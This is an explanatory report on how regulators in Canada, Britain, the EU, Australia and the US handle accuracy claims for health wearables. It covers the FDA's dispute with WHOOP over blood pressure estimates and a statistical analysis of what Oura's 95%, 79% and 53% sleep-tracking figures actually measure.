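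Another section of the Canadian Act covers advertisements that mention a test. The company must show that the tester had already published the statement or approved it in writing, and the advertisement must agree with what the tester published or approved. Suppose a university finds that the ring correctly recognises sleep 95% of the time, and the company advertises this as 95% accuracy on sleep stages. The Bureau could object because the two statements don't match, without having to find out how well the ring identifies stages.

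The Canadian Marketing Association's *AI Playbook* reports that Canada's Competition Bureau treats claims about AI abilities like any other claims, with no extra leeway for companies.

### Britain's advertising code and its new fines

In the United Kingdom, the duty to hold evidence in advance comes from an industry code. The Committee of Advertising Practice (CAP) writes the code, and the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), which the industry funds, rules on complaints. Under rule 3.7, marketers must hold "documentary evidence" for objective claims before submitting an advertisement for publication. If the evidence is inadequate, the ASA may treat the claim as misleading.

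According to advice from CAP's staff, reproduced by the law firm Wiggin, a later study might show that an advertisement wasn't misleading, but the advertiser will almost certainly still have broken rule 3.7. The ring maker would therefore lose in Britain for the same reason that Chatr lost in Canada, although the ASA can't fine it.

The ASA applies the rule to pictures and names as well as words. In June 2026 it ruled on an advertisement for an app called Blood Pressure, which showed a finger on a phone's fingerprint display alongside readings of 132 and 75 and a pulse of 78 (ASA, 2026). The ASA concluded that people would think the app measured blood pressure and heart rate. The developer, P&L Studio, didn't reply to the ASA's enquiries, and the ASA ruled against the advertisement because it had seen no evidence that the app could take these measurements. The ASA had found the advertisement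 with an AI system that searches for likely breaches, so no member of the public had to complain first.

In a related ASA ruling, HealthTracker Apps, the developer admitted that some of its images could suggest that the app took measurements, but said that Google's algorithms had generated them. Google said that its terms make advertisers responsible for following the code. The ASA upheld the complaint, so a ring maker probably couldn't blame advertising software for placing "95%" beside a photograph of a sleep clinic.

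A ruling on Hume Health is closer to the ring because it concerns a wearable and a smart scale. Hume's advertisements from January 2026 promised "the same data as those DEXA scans" from the scale. They called its AI-powered wristband "YOUR 2026 STROKE DETECTOR" and compared wearing it to wearing an intensive-care monitor. The ASA thought people would expect accuracy comparable to clinical testing. It had seen no evidence of such accuracy and found that the advertisements exaggerated what both products could do. It also ruled that Hume had made medical claims for unregistered products and discouraged people from seeking essential treatment.

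Hume didn't respond either, so neither its case nor P&L Studio's shows how the ASA would judge a real but mediocre study. The ASA also didn't establish that Hume's scale was inaccurate. It only had to find that the company had supplied no evidence, which is a big advantage over a buyer like Maurer in the Garmin case.

The ASA's weakness is enforcement. It told Hume not to run the advertisements again in their current form and referred the matter to CAP's compliance team. *Advertising body CAP acted without lawful authority, High Court rules* (Young, 2026) reports that, in a case involving a tax firm, the court found CAP had no power to judge advertisements and have them pulled from Facebook. CAP, not the ASA, had judged those advertisements, so the decision doesn't obviously affect ASA rulings. It could still make CAP more cautious about asking platforms to remove advertisements.

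The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), a government body, has far stronger powers. Since April 2025, under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, it can decide for itself that a company has broken consumer law and fine it up to 10% of worldwide turnover. The FTC has no comparable power. Companies can appeal the CMA's decisions in court.

But the Act doesn't contain a general rule like 3.7. The CMA's guidance, *Unfair commercial practices*, applies the law to anything a trader does that could affect consumers and their decisions. For the ring maker, the most relevant part is the ban on misleading information. If the June study confirmed the 95%, the CMA would have trouble calling the figure misleading. It might argue instead that publishing an untested number falls short of the professional diligence the Act also requires, but that is a less direct route than the FTC's.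 Britain can therefore impose large fines under the Act, but not for breaking the stricter rule 3.7.

### Evidence on demand in the European Union

Article 12 of the European Union's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005) requires member states' consumer laws to let courts or administrative authorities make a trader provide evidence that its factual claims are accurate, if this seems appropriate in the particular case. If the trader provides no evidence, or too little, the court or authority may treat the claims as inaccurate.

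These two powers are weaker than a reversal of the burden of proof. The directive leaves that burden to national law, and a judge doesn't have to use either power. Before demanding evidence, the judge must consider the legitimate interests of both sides. The ring maker could argue that its algorithm is a trade secret, but that is a poor reason to withhold the results of an accuracy study, because a table of right and wrong answers reveals little about how the software works.

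Article 12 also concerns whether a claim is accurate, and doesn't set a date by which the trader must have its evidence. A company that advertised in January without testing could answer a court's demand for evidence with a study from June. The directive is therefore more lenient than US law on timing, unless a country's own rules add a timing requirement.

Member states must let people or organisations with a legitimate interest, including competitors, challenge unfair practices in court or before an authority, and Article 12 applies in those proceedings. A French consumer association could ask a judge to make the ring maker produce its study, an option the advocacy group in *King Bio* did not have. Article 12 doesn't automatically extend to a customer who sues only for a refund, because it covers proceedings designed to stop unfair practices.

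The United Kingdom adopted rules similar to the European Union's while it was a member. Under *The Consumer Protection from Unfair Trading Regulations 2008*, a court considering an enforcement order could require evidence for any factual claim. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has since replaced those regulations.

Article 7 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation prohibits labels, instructions and advertising that may mislead users about a device's purpose, safety or performance, for example by attributing functions to it that it doesn't have. It also bans suggesting uses outside the purpose for which the manufacturer had the device assessed. Article 7 wouldn't apply to most sleep trackers, because it covers only medical devices, and a ring sold purely to help people understand their sleep usually isn't one. For devices it does cover, the regulation also requires manufacturers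 to assemble clinical evidence before they sell the product, which is more demanding than the ban on misleading claims.

### What an Australian substantiation notice can compel

Section 219 of the Australian Consumer Law lets a regulator, such as the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), send a company a substantiation notice. The company normally has 21 days to provide information or documents that could support its claim. The ACCC doesn't have to suspect that the claim is false, so it could send a notice to every ring maker that advertises an accuracy figure.

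The substantiation notice requires the company to hand over the evidence it has, but not to prove its claim. Ignoring the notice or answering with false information is a separate violation. The company doesn't have to run a study, and it doesn't break the law merely because its evidence is weak or was collected after the advertisement appeared. An individual trader can refuse to answer if the answer might be self-incriminating.

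If the ring maker replied that it had never tested the ring, that would help the ACCC focus its investigation, but the ACCC would still have to prove in court that the 95% figure was false or misleading. It could commission a sleep-laboratory study. It could also argue, much as the FTC does, that a precise percentage implies that someone measured it, but it would have to persuade the judge that the advertisement gave that impression. The FTC can also demand documents during its investigations, so the Australian notice is mostly a faster way to do what American officials can already do.

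Australian law is tougher on claims about the future. Under section 4, a prediction or promise is misleading if the company lacked reasonable grounds when it made it, and a court will presume there were none unless the company offers some evidence. Evidence removes the presumption but doesn't guarantee a win. The section would cover "You will sleep better within a month" but not "95% accurate", which describes the ring as it is now. It also applies when a customer sues, so an Australian buyer has an advantage over a Californian one in a dispute about promised benefits, but not in one about accuracy.

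### The untested score again

The differences matter most for a claim that nobody has tested, such as the imaginary watch's "resilience score". In Canada, the Bureau could win a case about the score by pointing to the missing evidence, as the FTC could in the United States. Private parties might be able to do the same. The Competition Act allows them to bring deceptive-marketing cases if they first get permission under section 103.1. It bars them from using the rule on a business's environmental claims, but not from using the testing rule. A rival or consumer group with permission could therefore make the company prove that it had tested the score, without doing its own study.

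A British customer could complain to the ASA for free and get the claim withdrawn, but wouldn't get any money back. An Australian customer would be about as badly placed as a Californian one. The ACCC could confirm that the company had no evidence, but it would have as much trouble as the customer proving the score wrong.

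## Where wellness claims become medical claims

The ASA's ruling against Hume Health covered both missing evidence and medical claims for unregistered products. American law mostly leaves these two problems to different agencies. The FTC deals with missing evidence, while the FDA first considers whether the product is a medical device. That depends more on the purpose for which the company sells the product than on its sensor.

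Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a product is a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, or for affecting the structure or function of the body. The FDA may infer this intended use from the company's statements, the product's design and the circumstances of its sale, so a product labeled "not a medical device" can still be one. Since 2016 the Act's definition of a device has excluded software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease.

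The FDA treats a portable blood oxygen monitor for hikers as a wellness product in its guidance document *General Wellness* (2026). If the maker sold the same monitor to help lung patients decide when they need treatment, the monitor would be a medical device.

### Clearance, enforcement discretion and proof

The FDA clears a device for a stated use after reviewing a submission about it. WHOOP has clearance for its electrocardiogram feature, which records the heart's electrical activity, but that clearance is no evidence for its blood pressure estimates or its Recovery score. The American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know* advises clinicians to check how well researchers have validated a cuffless device even if the FDA has cleared it.

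Enforcement discretion means the FDA chooses not to apply the device rules to a product. The agency doesn't test the product first, and it warns in the guidance that fitting the wellness policy doesn't establish that a product is safe or effective.

Proof of an advertising claim is separate from compliance with device law. A company with an excellent accuracy study could satisfy the FTC and still break device law by selling a diagnostic product without authorisation. The FDA could also leave a company alone even if it has no study to support its claims.

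### The dispute over WHOOP's blood pressure feature

WHOOP launched Blood Pressure Insights in May 2025. Users first calibrate the feature by entering readings from an ordinary cuff. Each morning, the software combines those readings with pulse data from the night to estimate systolic pressure (when the heart beats) and diastolic pressure (when it rests between beats).

After two meetings with WHOOP, the FDA concluded that the company's blood pressure feature was an unauthorised medical device. In its *Warning Letter* (2025) of July 14, the agency argued that estimating blood pressure is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, regardless of the company's wellness claims. It also cited WHOOP's promise of "medical-grade health & performance insights", its statement that "Higher blood pressure may be an indicator of poor sleep", and its gauge, which used green, yellow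 and orange to show a target range. The FDA judged that WHOOP's disclaimers couldn't outweigh this evidence, and noted that some people were using the feature to monitor their hypertension.

The agency also argued that the feature would fall outside the wellness policy regardless of its intended use, because a wrong reading is dangerous. Someone with hypertension who sees a falsely low number may feel reassured. If a doctor then records a high reading, both patient and doctor may blame the stress of the visit, and treatment may be delayed or never start.

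WHOOP replied that the feature helps people understand how their bodies respond to daily life and doesn't diagnose anything, much like its breathing rate and heart rate variability readings. It said it stood by the accuracy of the estimates, "which the FDA has not questioned". The warning letter didn't question their accuracy, but it isn't evidence that they are accurate either, because the FDA didn't need to show that the readings were wrong to argue that WHOOP needed permission to sell them.

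In August, Bloomberg Government's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025) reported that WHOOP had refused to disable the feature. In September, the FDA told consumers not to use any unauthorised wearable that claimed to measure blood pressure. It wrote in *Do Not Use Unauthorized Devices for Measuring Blood Pressure* (2025) that such products were neither solely for wellness nor low risk.

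Less than four months later, the agency reversed itself. Its revised guidance of January 6, 2026 gives an example of an acceptable wellness product, a wristband that reports sleep, pulse and blood pressure to assess recovery. This description closely fits WHOOP.

The FDA's *Closeout Letter* (2026) followed on June 17. The agency cited the new guidance and WHOOP's changes to the product and its labelling, and wrote that it did not intend to enforce the device requirements for the feature "as modified". The letter didn't list the changes or comment on accuracy. A WHOOP spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the company had adjusted the boundaries on the dial so that nobody would mistake them for a clinical classification. According to Fierce Biotech's *FDA drops blood pressure device enforcement against Whoop*, the company called the changes "purely visual".

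If that description is right, the FDA could drop the case without any improvement in the estimates themselves. Both the policy and the dial had changed. WHOOP could truthfully advertise that the FDA had closed the matter, but presenting the closeout as proof that the numbers are accurate would mislead people.

### What the 2026 guidance requires

The FDA may now treat a product that estimates blood pressure, oxygen saturation or blood glucose as a wellness product if the maker intends the readings solely for wellness. The product must also meet six conditions:

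- It is non-invasive and not an implant.
- It doesn't involve technology that could endanger people without specific regulatory controls.
- Its purpose isn't to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease.
- It isn't a substitute for a device the FDA has authorised.
- It doesn't prompt or guide specific clinical action or medical management.
- It doesn't show values that mimic clinical ones unless the maker has validated them.

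Only the last condition concerns accuracy, and it is loose. At the FDA's *Town Hall* (2026) in February, an official said a manufacturer could validate a value through its own testing or by publishing results in a peer-reviewed journal. The FDA has "no specific requirements for validation" under the policy, though it encourages companies to consider existing standards and publish their results. If a company doesn't publish, the agency may ask for a summary. The guidance sets neither a minimum number of participants nor a maximum error.

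A glucose sensor with microneedles can't qualify as a wellness product, even if its values are validated, because it pierces the skin. A watch that estimated glucose with light could qualify in principle, but the FDA warned in an earlier notice, *Do Not Use Smartwatches or Smart Rings to Measure Blood Glucose*, that it hadn't authorised any watch or ring to do this on its own. The requirement that values be validated is therefore the main protection against a watch that displays plausible but meaningless glucose numbers.

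Who a product is for can also matter. The official said that measuring a baby's blood oxygen might not count as wellness, which is a warning to makers of smart baby monitors.

The guidance also restricts how a company can advertise the validation it has done. A product loses its wellness status if its maker claims clinical accuracy, clinical equivalence or "medical grade" quality. So a company has to validate its blood pressure values against clinical ones, but can't advertise them as clinically accurate. It could perhaps report the average difference from a cuff in seated adults, although the FDA hasn't explained when a test result becomes a claim of clinical accuracy. Oura's 95% claim might raise the same problem, because it refers to a clinical sleep lab.

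### One notification in seven versions

Suppose a wristband detects that someone's resting heart rate has been high for several days. A wellness product may suggest seeing a health professional, but the FDA limits how it may do so. The table applies the guidance and the officials' explanations to different wordings of the message.

| Notification | Within the wellness policy? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
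| "Your resting heart rate was high this week. If that surprises you, talk to your doctor." | Yes | It closely follows an example from the town hall |
| "Your resting heart rate was nine beats above your usual level." | Yes | It compares the wearer with their own baseline |
| "Your resting heart rate was above 100." | No, if the company chose the number | 100 beats per minute is a clinical threshold for tachycardia, an abnormally fast heart rate |
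| "Your resting heart rate was abnormal." | No | It characterises the reading as abnormal |
| "You may have tachycardia." | No | It names a medical condition |
| "Your resting heart rate was high. Ask your doctor for a beta blocker." | No | It recommends a treatment |
| The first message, on a flashing red screen | Probably not | Colours can also present a reading as abnormal |

The third version would probably be acceptable if the wearer had set 100 as a personal limit. Oddly, the company may also program the band to send the first message whenever the rate passes 100, a medical threshold, as long as the message doesn't reveal the number.

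These distinctions are workable, but they don't depend on whether the band measured the pulse correctly. If it read 20 beats per minute too high, the first message would be as wrong as the fifth, though it might frighten the user less.

### What studies show about blood pressure without a cuff

A blood pressure cuff squeezes the arm and measures pressure fairly directly. Most cuffless devices instead infer it from the shape or timing of the pulse, often with machine learning. The American Heart Association's *Cuffless Devices for the Measurement of Blood Pressure* (2025) explains that the output often represents a change from the calibration reading rather than a direct measurement. Movement, posture and the sensor's position can distort the output, but researchers have mostly tested these devices at rest and immediately after calibration.

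Such a test can make a useless device look accurate. If a cuff reads 128 and a band repeats that number ten minutes later, the band will probably be close to the wearer's actual blood pressure, even if its sensor contributes nothing.

For companies that want clearance, the FDA's draft *Cuffless Non-invasive Blood Pressure Measuring Devices* (2026), published 17 days after the wellness guidance, recommends three tests for devices that need calibration. A static test checks accuracy soon after setup. A stability test checks accuracy over the full period the company claims the calibration lasts. A change test checks whether the device follows a real rise or fall in blood pressure, with at least 30% of readings taken after a large increase and at least 30% after a large decrease. For systolic pressure, "large" means at least 15 mmHg (millimetres of mercury).

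In each test, the average error should be no more than 5 mmHg in either direction, and the standard deviation of the errors, a measure of their spread, should be below 8. The band that always repeats its calibration value would fail the change test. Suppose true pressure is 15 higher in 30% of readings, 15 lower in another 30% and unchanged in the rest. The errors cancel out, so the average error is zero, but the standard deviation is

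√(0.6 × 15²) ≈ 11.6 mmHg.

A device can also pass and still be imprecise. If its errors follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation just under 8 mmHg, about one reading in five will be off by more than 10 mmHg. A 2026 review, *Advancements and challenges in blood pressure monitoring using pulse wave propagation*, concludes that meeting the 5-and-8 criterion doesn't by itself demonstrate accuracy, even at rest.

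The draft also recommends at least 85 participants aged 21 to 50, another 85 for each special population, such as people over 50, and a spread of skin tones. A company using the wellness policy doesn't have to follow any of this.

Research on a bracelet made by the Swiss company Aktiia shows why a device's ability to track change needs its own test. In *Aktiia cuffless blood pressure monitor yields equivalent daytime blood pressure measurements*, Almeida, Cortés and colleagues (2023) compared the bracelet with a portable cuff monitor in 52 cardiac rehabilitation patients. They found no significant difference between the bracelet's seven-day daytime averages and one day of cuff readings. Several of the researchers worked for Aktiia. The result is encouraging for group averages, but these would also match if the bracelet read 10 mmHg too high in half the patients and 10 mmHg too low in the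 other half.

A later review, *History and evolution of blood pressure measurement*, reports that an independent study found the bracelet did not accurately track the normal fall in blood pressure at night or the effects of medication. The FDA has since cleared an Aktiia system, and the earlier result may not apply to that version. In *Continual Versus Occasional Blood Pressure (COOL-BP) in Remote Hypertension Management*, however, a cuffless device and home cuff readings agreed well on how much systolic pressure changed after a medication adjustment, although that comparison included only a small number of patients.

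Findings about one device don't transfer readily to another, because the sensors, algorithms and calibration differ. Samsung, for example, tells Australian users that its watch stops taking readings 28 days after calibration, while WHOOP describes its calibration as a one-time step. WHOOP would need data showing that its estimates stay accurate for as long as people rely on the original cuff readings, though this difference doesn't show that they drift.

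WHOOP also tells users that the feature can help them see how poor sleep, stress and hard training affect their blood pressure, which is a claim about tracking change within one person. WHOOP's *Blood Pressure Insights* describes training and validating the model against cuff readings taken from thousands of users shortly after they woke, but it gives no error figures and does not mention testing whether the model can track changes in a person's blood pressure. In another article, *Blood Pressure Insights for Performance, Sleep, and Recovery*, the company acknowledges that it tested the feature internally and that nobody has validated it independently.

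### Who should check accuracy

Supporters of the looser policy have a good legal argument. Karow (2026) points out in *WHOOP, There It Is* that under the theory of inherent association, a bathroom scale would be a medical device, since doctors use weight to diagnose obesity. Almost any measurement of the body can contribute to a diagnosis, so the theory would leave little of the exemption Congress created. In *FDA's 2026 Guidance on General Wellness Devices*, Troutman Pepper Locke also considers the new position more faithful to the agency's focus on intended use.

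Another, more practical argument is that high blood pressure often causes no symptoms, so a band might prompt someone who never visits a doctor to get a proper test. A band can also collect data during sleep without a cuff that inflates and wakes the wearer. Karow reports that FDA commissioner Marty Makary defended the change by arguing that companies should be able to provide information without FDA regulation.

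Karow asks what harm there is in giving people with hypertension an idea of their blood pressure, since they will probably seek proper testing if they see warning signs. But in 2025 the FDA was concerned about falsely normal readings, which give no warning. The new guidance doesn't really address that concern. The agency's definition of low risk focuses on invasive products and physical hazards such as lasers. In an example about an exercise tracker, the FDA mentions inaccuracy as a risk but still classifies the product as low risk because its maker makes no disease claims. That reasoning is sensible for calories burned but less convincing for blood pressure, because people may act on the reading whatever the advertisement says.

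The policy therefore leaves much of the checking of accuracy to advertising law, which is usually enforced after people have bought the product. The FDA also doesn't intend to enforce its rules on reporting device problems for wellness products, so it may learn less about wrong readings. It has drafted stricter tests for medical oximeters, partly because skin pigmentation can affect the accuracy of their blood oxygen readings, but MedTech Dive notes that the draft doesn't cover wellness oximeters, including many sold in pharmacies and online.

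Advertising law can still require serious evidence, as the FTC's order over the Instant Blood Pressure app did. The FTC could also use the FDA's draft guidance on cuffless blood pressure devices as evidence of what experts expect, even against a company that doesn't need FDA clearance. The company would have a weak defence in saying it promised only a wellness trend if its advertisement showed a reading such as 118/76, because most people have seen such numbers only on a blood pressure monitor.

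## What an accuracy figure means in sleep tracking

A sleep tracker sorts each moment of the night into a category, and each label is either right or wrong, so makers advertise the percentage of labels that are right. Three percentages circulate for Oura's rings: 95%, 79% and 53%. Researchers obtained all three by comparing a ring with polysomnography, but they counted different things, studied different sleepers and used different versions of the software.

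### How technicians score a night

A technician divides the polysomnography recording into 30-second epochs (960 in eight hours) and labels each one as awake, REM, or one of three stages of non-REM sleep. N1 is the transition into sleep, N2 is somewhat deeper, and N3 is deep sleep, which has large, slow brain waves. Sleep trackers usually merge N1 and N2 into "light sleep", which leaves four labels.

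An epoch can contain signs of two stages, so the technician scoring it has to use judgement. *The Promise of Sleep* (Altini and Kinnunen, 2021) puts agreement between scorers at 82–83%, with N1 the hardest stage to agree on, so two experts disagree about roughly one epoch in six. Oura's lead algorithm scientist for sleep says scorers disagree more often about people with sleep disorders.

A ring that matched the technician on 95% of stages would agree with that technician far more often than a second technician does. A sleep scientist would therefore probably suspect that "95% Sleep Staging Accuracy" means something else, but a shopper has no reason to.

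Oura cites how often sleep technicians agree with each other to show that its own 76–79% on four stages is a strong result. The comparison slightly favors the ring because the technicians were choosing among five stages. They would probably agree more often on four, since merging N1 with N2 removes some of their disagreements.

### How a ring infers the stages

Like WHOOP's strap, Oura's ring relies on a model trained against polysomnography. In Altini and Kinnunen's study, the ring recorded movement 50 times a second, the pulse wave 125 times a second and finger temperature every ten seconds. Altini and Kinnunen used these signals to calculate features such as heart rate, heart rate variability and breathing rate, and expressed most of the features relative to the rest of the same night.

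The researchers compared four models, each with more information than the last:

| Information in the model | Accuracy, four stages | Accuracy, asleep or awake |
|---|---|---|
| Movement | 57% | 94% |
| Plus finger temperature | 60% | 95% |
| Plus heart rate and its variability | 76% | 96% |
| Plus time of night | 79% | 96% |

Movement data alone gives a high score for telling sleep from wakefulness but separates the sleep stages poorly. Adding pulse data accounts for most of the improvement in separating the stages. The last three percentage points come from curves the researchers gave the model, not from a sensor. These curves represent the body clock, the fading need for sleep and the time elapsed, and they were included because deep sleep usually comes early in the night and REM sleep late. They help with a typical sleeper but could cause errors for someone whose night follows an unusual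 pattern.

### Four ways to count correct labels

When a device only has to tell sleep from wakefulness, researchers use four main statistics:

sensitivity = sleep labelled as sleep ÷ all sleep

specificity = wakefulness labelled as wakefulness ÷ all wakefulness

overall accuracy = correct labels ÷ all labels

Cohen's kappa = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

In the last formula, *p*ₒ is the overall accuracy and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if the device assigned its labels at random in the same proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

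Suppose someone spends 480 minutes in bed and sleeps for 420 of them. One device always reports "asleep". Another has 95% sensitivity and 40% specificity for detecting sleep.

| | Always reports "asleep" | 95% sensitivity, 40% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep labelled correctly | 420 of 420 minutes | 399 of 420 minutes |
| Wakefulness labelled correctly | 0 of 60 minutes | 24 of 60 minutes |
| Overall accuracy | 420 ÷ 480 = 87.5% | 423 ÷ 480 = 88.1% |
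| Agreement expected by chance | 87.5% | 80.5% |
| Kappa | 0 | 0.39 |

For the second device, the chance figure comes from multiplying the true and reported shares of sleep, doing the same for wakefulness, and adding the results:

*p*ₑ = (420/480 × 435/480) + (60/480 × 45/480) = 0.805

*κ* = (0.881 − 0.805) ÷ (1 − 0.805) ≈ 0.39

The first device is useless, but its accuracy is almost the same as the second's because most of the night is sleep. The difference shows up in specificity, the share of waking time that a device correctly identifies. This is why the buyers suing Fitbit emphasized a 2012 study that measured its tracker's specificity at 19.8%.

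Some researchers treat wakefulness, rather than sleep, as the state to detect, which swaps sensitivity and specificity. Altini and Kinnunen report a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 98% for their full model, while Oura lists the same 98% as sensitivity. Neither is wrong, but a copywriter who took the larger number from each paper could easily compare different measures.

### What Oura's 95% counts

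Oura's *Standing Behind Our Science* confirms Budhraja's account that the 95% refers to telling sleep from wakefulness. The company lists five studies in support, published between 2021 and 2024. Sensitivity ranged from 94% to 98% and was 95% in three of the studies. Overall accuracy was 96% in the 2021 study and 91–93% in the four later ones.

The number advertised as "accuracy" therefore fits sensitivity much better than accuracy. Sensitivity is also the easiest of the four statistics to score well on, because a device that always reports "asleep" gets 100%.

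Oura's best defence is that researchers call this task "2-stage classification", so "sleep staging" is arguably correct jargon. But its app shows customers light, deep and REM sleep, so they will probably think the percentage covers those stages. Even readers who know the jargon would expect "accuracy" to mean overall accuracy.

The figure is also weak evidence that Oura is better than its rivals. *Accuracy of Three Commercial Wearable Devices for Sleep Tracking in Healthy Adults* (Robbins et al., 2024) tested a third-generation Oura ring, an Apple Watch and a Fitbit on 35 people for one night. According to Sleep Review, all three had a sensitivity of at least 95%.

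Oura's ring seems to detect wakefulness much better than early trackers did. *Smart Ring in Clinical Medicine*, a 2025 review, gives its specificity as 83% in the study by Robbins and colleagues and 73–75% in a larger Japanese study. At those rates, the app would record about 44 to 50 minutes of an hour spent awake as wakefulness.

### From 79% to 53%

Oura's older advertised accuracy of 79% matches Altini and Kinnunen's result for four sleep stages. The 53% figure comes from *Performance of wearable finger ring trackers for diagnostic sleep measurement* (Herberger, Aurnhammer and colleagues, 2025), which tested patients at a Berlin sleep clinic. Thomas Svensson and colleagues at the University of Tokyo (2024) tested Oura's newer software on healthy adults. Clarkson Law Firm's case against Oura relies on the Berlin study and on a comparison of younger and older adults by Searles and colleagues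 (2026).

| | Altini and Kinnunen | Svensson and colleagues | Herberger and colleagues | Searles and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 106 healthy people aged 15–73, 440 nights | 96 healthy adults aged 20–70, up to three nights each | 45 patients, 31 usable nights | 13 adults aged 19–24 and 19 aged 56–80, one night each |
| Reference method | Polysomnography at home or in a laboratory | Portable polysomnography in a hotel | Polysomnography in a clinic | Polysomnography |
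| Ring | Research version of Gen2, with a new model | Gen3, Algorithm 2.0 | Gen3, 2022 software | Oura Ring, beside three other devices |
| Asleep or awake | 96% accurate | 92% accurate | 85% accurate | Older adults: 75.5 minutes too little sleep on average |
| Stages | 79% accurate on four | 75.5% (light) to 90.6% (REM) | 53% accurate on four | Older adults: 71.5 minutes too much deep sleep on average |
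| Funding and ties | Oura's own researchers | Partly Oura-funded | Independently funded, according to Clarkson Law Firm | Independently funded, according to Clarkson Law Firm |

Oura says it took no part in analysing the Tokyo data or writing the paper.

The 79% is evidence about a method more than a finished product. Altini and Kinnunen used cross-validation, splitting their data into five parts and testing the model on each part after training it on the other four. Many people contributed several nights, and the paper doesn't specify whether all of one person's nights stayed in the same part. If they didn't, the model was sometimes tested on people whose other nights it had trained on, which may be easier than classifying a new customer's sleep. When Robbins and colleagues tested the ring with its newer software, agreement on four stages was 76.3%. That is reassuringly close, although Robbins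 is a medical advisor to Oura.

The same data can also produce higher accuracy figures. Altini and Kinnunen report accuracies of 96% for wakefulness, 80% for light sleep, 91% for deep sleep and 91% for REM sleep. For deep sleep, they counted an epoch as correct if the ring and the technician agreed on whether it was deep sleep, even if they disagreed on which other stage it was. A ring that never reported deep sleep would score at least 78% on this measure in their sample, because deep sleep was about a fifth of all sleep.

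These figures are compatible with 79% overall. If the ring labels a REM epoch as light sleep, that counts as an error for both stages, so the overall error is half the sum of the four separate errors:

(3.62% + 19.80% + 9.36% + 9.13%) ÷ 2 ≈ 21%

A company could therefore use one experiment to advertise its ring as "91% accurate on deep sleep" and "79% accurate on sleep stages", even though the ring detected only 74% of the deep sleep. If the Tokyo team calculated its stage figures in the same way, its overall accuracy on four stages was at most 75.5%, the figure for light sleep.

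Oura also highlights an adjusted kappa of 0.83–0.84 from the Tokyo study and calls it near-perfect agreement. For two labels, this adjusted version sets chance agreement at 50%, so it equals twice the overall accuracy, minus one. The device that always reports "asleep" would get 0.75. The study's sensitivity, specificity and accuracy imply an ordinary kappa of roughly 0.65, which is still a good result for a ring.

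### How much the Berlin result proves

The kappa for four stages in the Berlin study was 0.31, and the ring recognised only 46% of the time patients were awake.

Oura makes several objections. The researchers used only two ring sizes, and 14 of the 45 patients produced no usable ring data. They compared five-minute blocks from Oura's ring with 30-second epochs from the laboratory, so a block could omit a one-minute awakening, which would then count as an error. They excluded epochs with no ring data, which are usually counted as wakefulness. A single technician scored each night. Most importantly, they collected the data between August and November 2022, before a major upgrade to Oura's algorithm.

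The objection about the algorithm is the strongest. Miller, Sargent and Roach (2022), in *A Validation of Six Wearable Devices for Estimating Sleep*, tested a second-generation Oura ring on healthy adults. The ring was 89% accurate at telling sleep from wakefulness but only 61% accurate at identifying sleep stages. The older software was well below 79% even in healthy people, so the Berlin patients' disorders can't account for the whole gap. When Oura announced its new model, it published a statement that put the accuracy of earlier wearables at 60–65%.

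The other objections are reasonable, but Oura doesn't estimate how many points each problem lowered the accuracy figure by. The objection about five-minute blocks would also matter less if customers see their own sleep in such blocks. The Berlin result can't establish that a ring sold in 2026 is right only half the time. *Smart Ring in Clinical Medicine* obscures this by describing the "latest" third-generation ring's high sensitivity and then giving 53.18% for its sleep staging, as though the same software produced both results.

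### A small average error can hide a bad night

In the Berlin study, the ring underestimated deep sleep by an average of six minutes, but the error for individual patients ranged from 211.5 minutes too little to 141.5 minutes too much. The average was small because errors in opposite directions cancelled out, as in the blood pressure examples.

Bias is the average difference between the device and the reference, and the limits of agreement are the range that should contain about 95% of those differences. Miller, Sargent and Roach found a bias of 1.5 minutes for total sleep time, with limits of agreement 73.6 minutes on either side of it. A company could truthfully advertise that the ring was within two minutes of the laboratory measurement on average, but many buyers would take this to mean that it was within two minutes on any given night.

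Bias can also change with the amount being measured. Altini and Kinnunen give a formula for deep sleep, in which *x* is the true number of minutes:

average error = 26.85 − 0.32*x*

Someone with 40 minutes of deep sleep would see about 54 on average, and someone with 140 minutes would see about 122. The model overestimates low amounts of deep sleep and underestimates high ones, so people with the least deep sleep get the largest overestimates. Even in Oura's own research, the limits of agreement are about 53 minutes on either side of the average reading, so a night with 90 minutes of deep sleep could appear in the app as anything from about 35 to 141 minutes.

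If the errors are independent from night to night, averaging over a week would shrink them by a factor of √7, or about 2.6, from 53 minutes to 20. An error that the ring repeats every night for the same person would not shrink. Herberger and colleagues recorded each patient for only one night, so their data can't separate the two kinds of error.

The results for older adults are harder to attribute to random error because they are averages. If the averages that Searles and colleagues report cover the same nights, the ring overestimated older adults' deep sleep by 71.5 minutes and underestimated their total sleep by 75.5 minutes, so it must have underestimated light and REM sleep combined by nearly two and a half hours. The study included 19 older adults for one night each, which makes the result a reason to test more older people rather than a reliable estimate of the error.

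### Healthy volunteers, patients and buyers

The Berlin patients had conditions such as severe sleep apnoea, chronic insomnia and narcolepsy. Their results fit poorly with a claim aimed at healthy buyers, partly because overall accuracy depends on how much of the time in bed a person sleeps. If someone who sleeps for only 60% of that time uses the device with 95% sensitivity and 40% specificity, its overall accuracy falls from 88% to 73%. The device detects sleep and wakefulness as well as before, but the person is awake for longer, and the device detects wakefulness less reliably than sleep.

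A device itself can also perform worse when sleep is disturbed. All three rings that Herberger and colleagues tested overestimated sleep efficiency, the share of time in bed spent asleep, when it was low.

But healthy volunteers may be an equally poor match for the people who buy sleep trackers. Robbins and colleagues wrote that people who sleep badly are likely to be looking for such devices, and that testing the devices on them is "imperative". *Can a Commercially Available Smartwatch Device Accurately Measure Nighttime Sleep Outcomes* reports a similar problem with a Fitbit Sense, which detected sleep well in people with insomnia and knee osteoarthritis but had trouble with sleep stages and with wakefulness, which someone with insomnia probably cares about most.

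The FTC's staff expect a study's sample to resemble the product's customers. For a ring sold to adults in general, the sample would include good and poor sleepers of various ages, with separate results for each group. Oura's explanation limits the 76–79% figure for four sleep stages to healthy adults, but the advertised 95% claim has no such limit.

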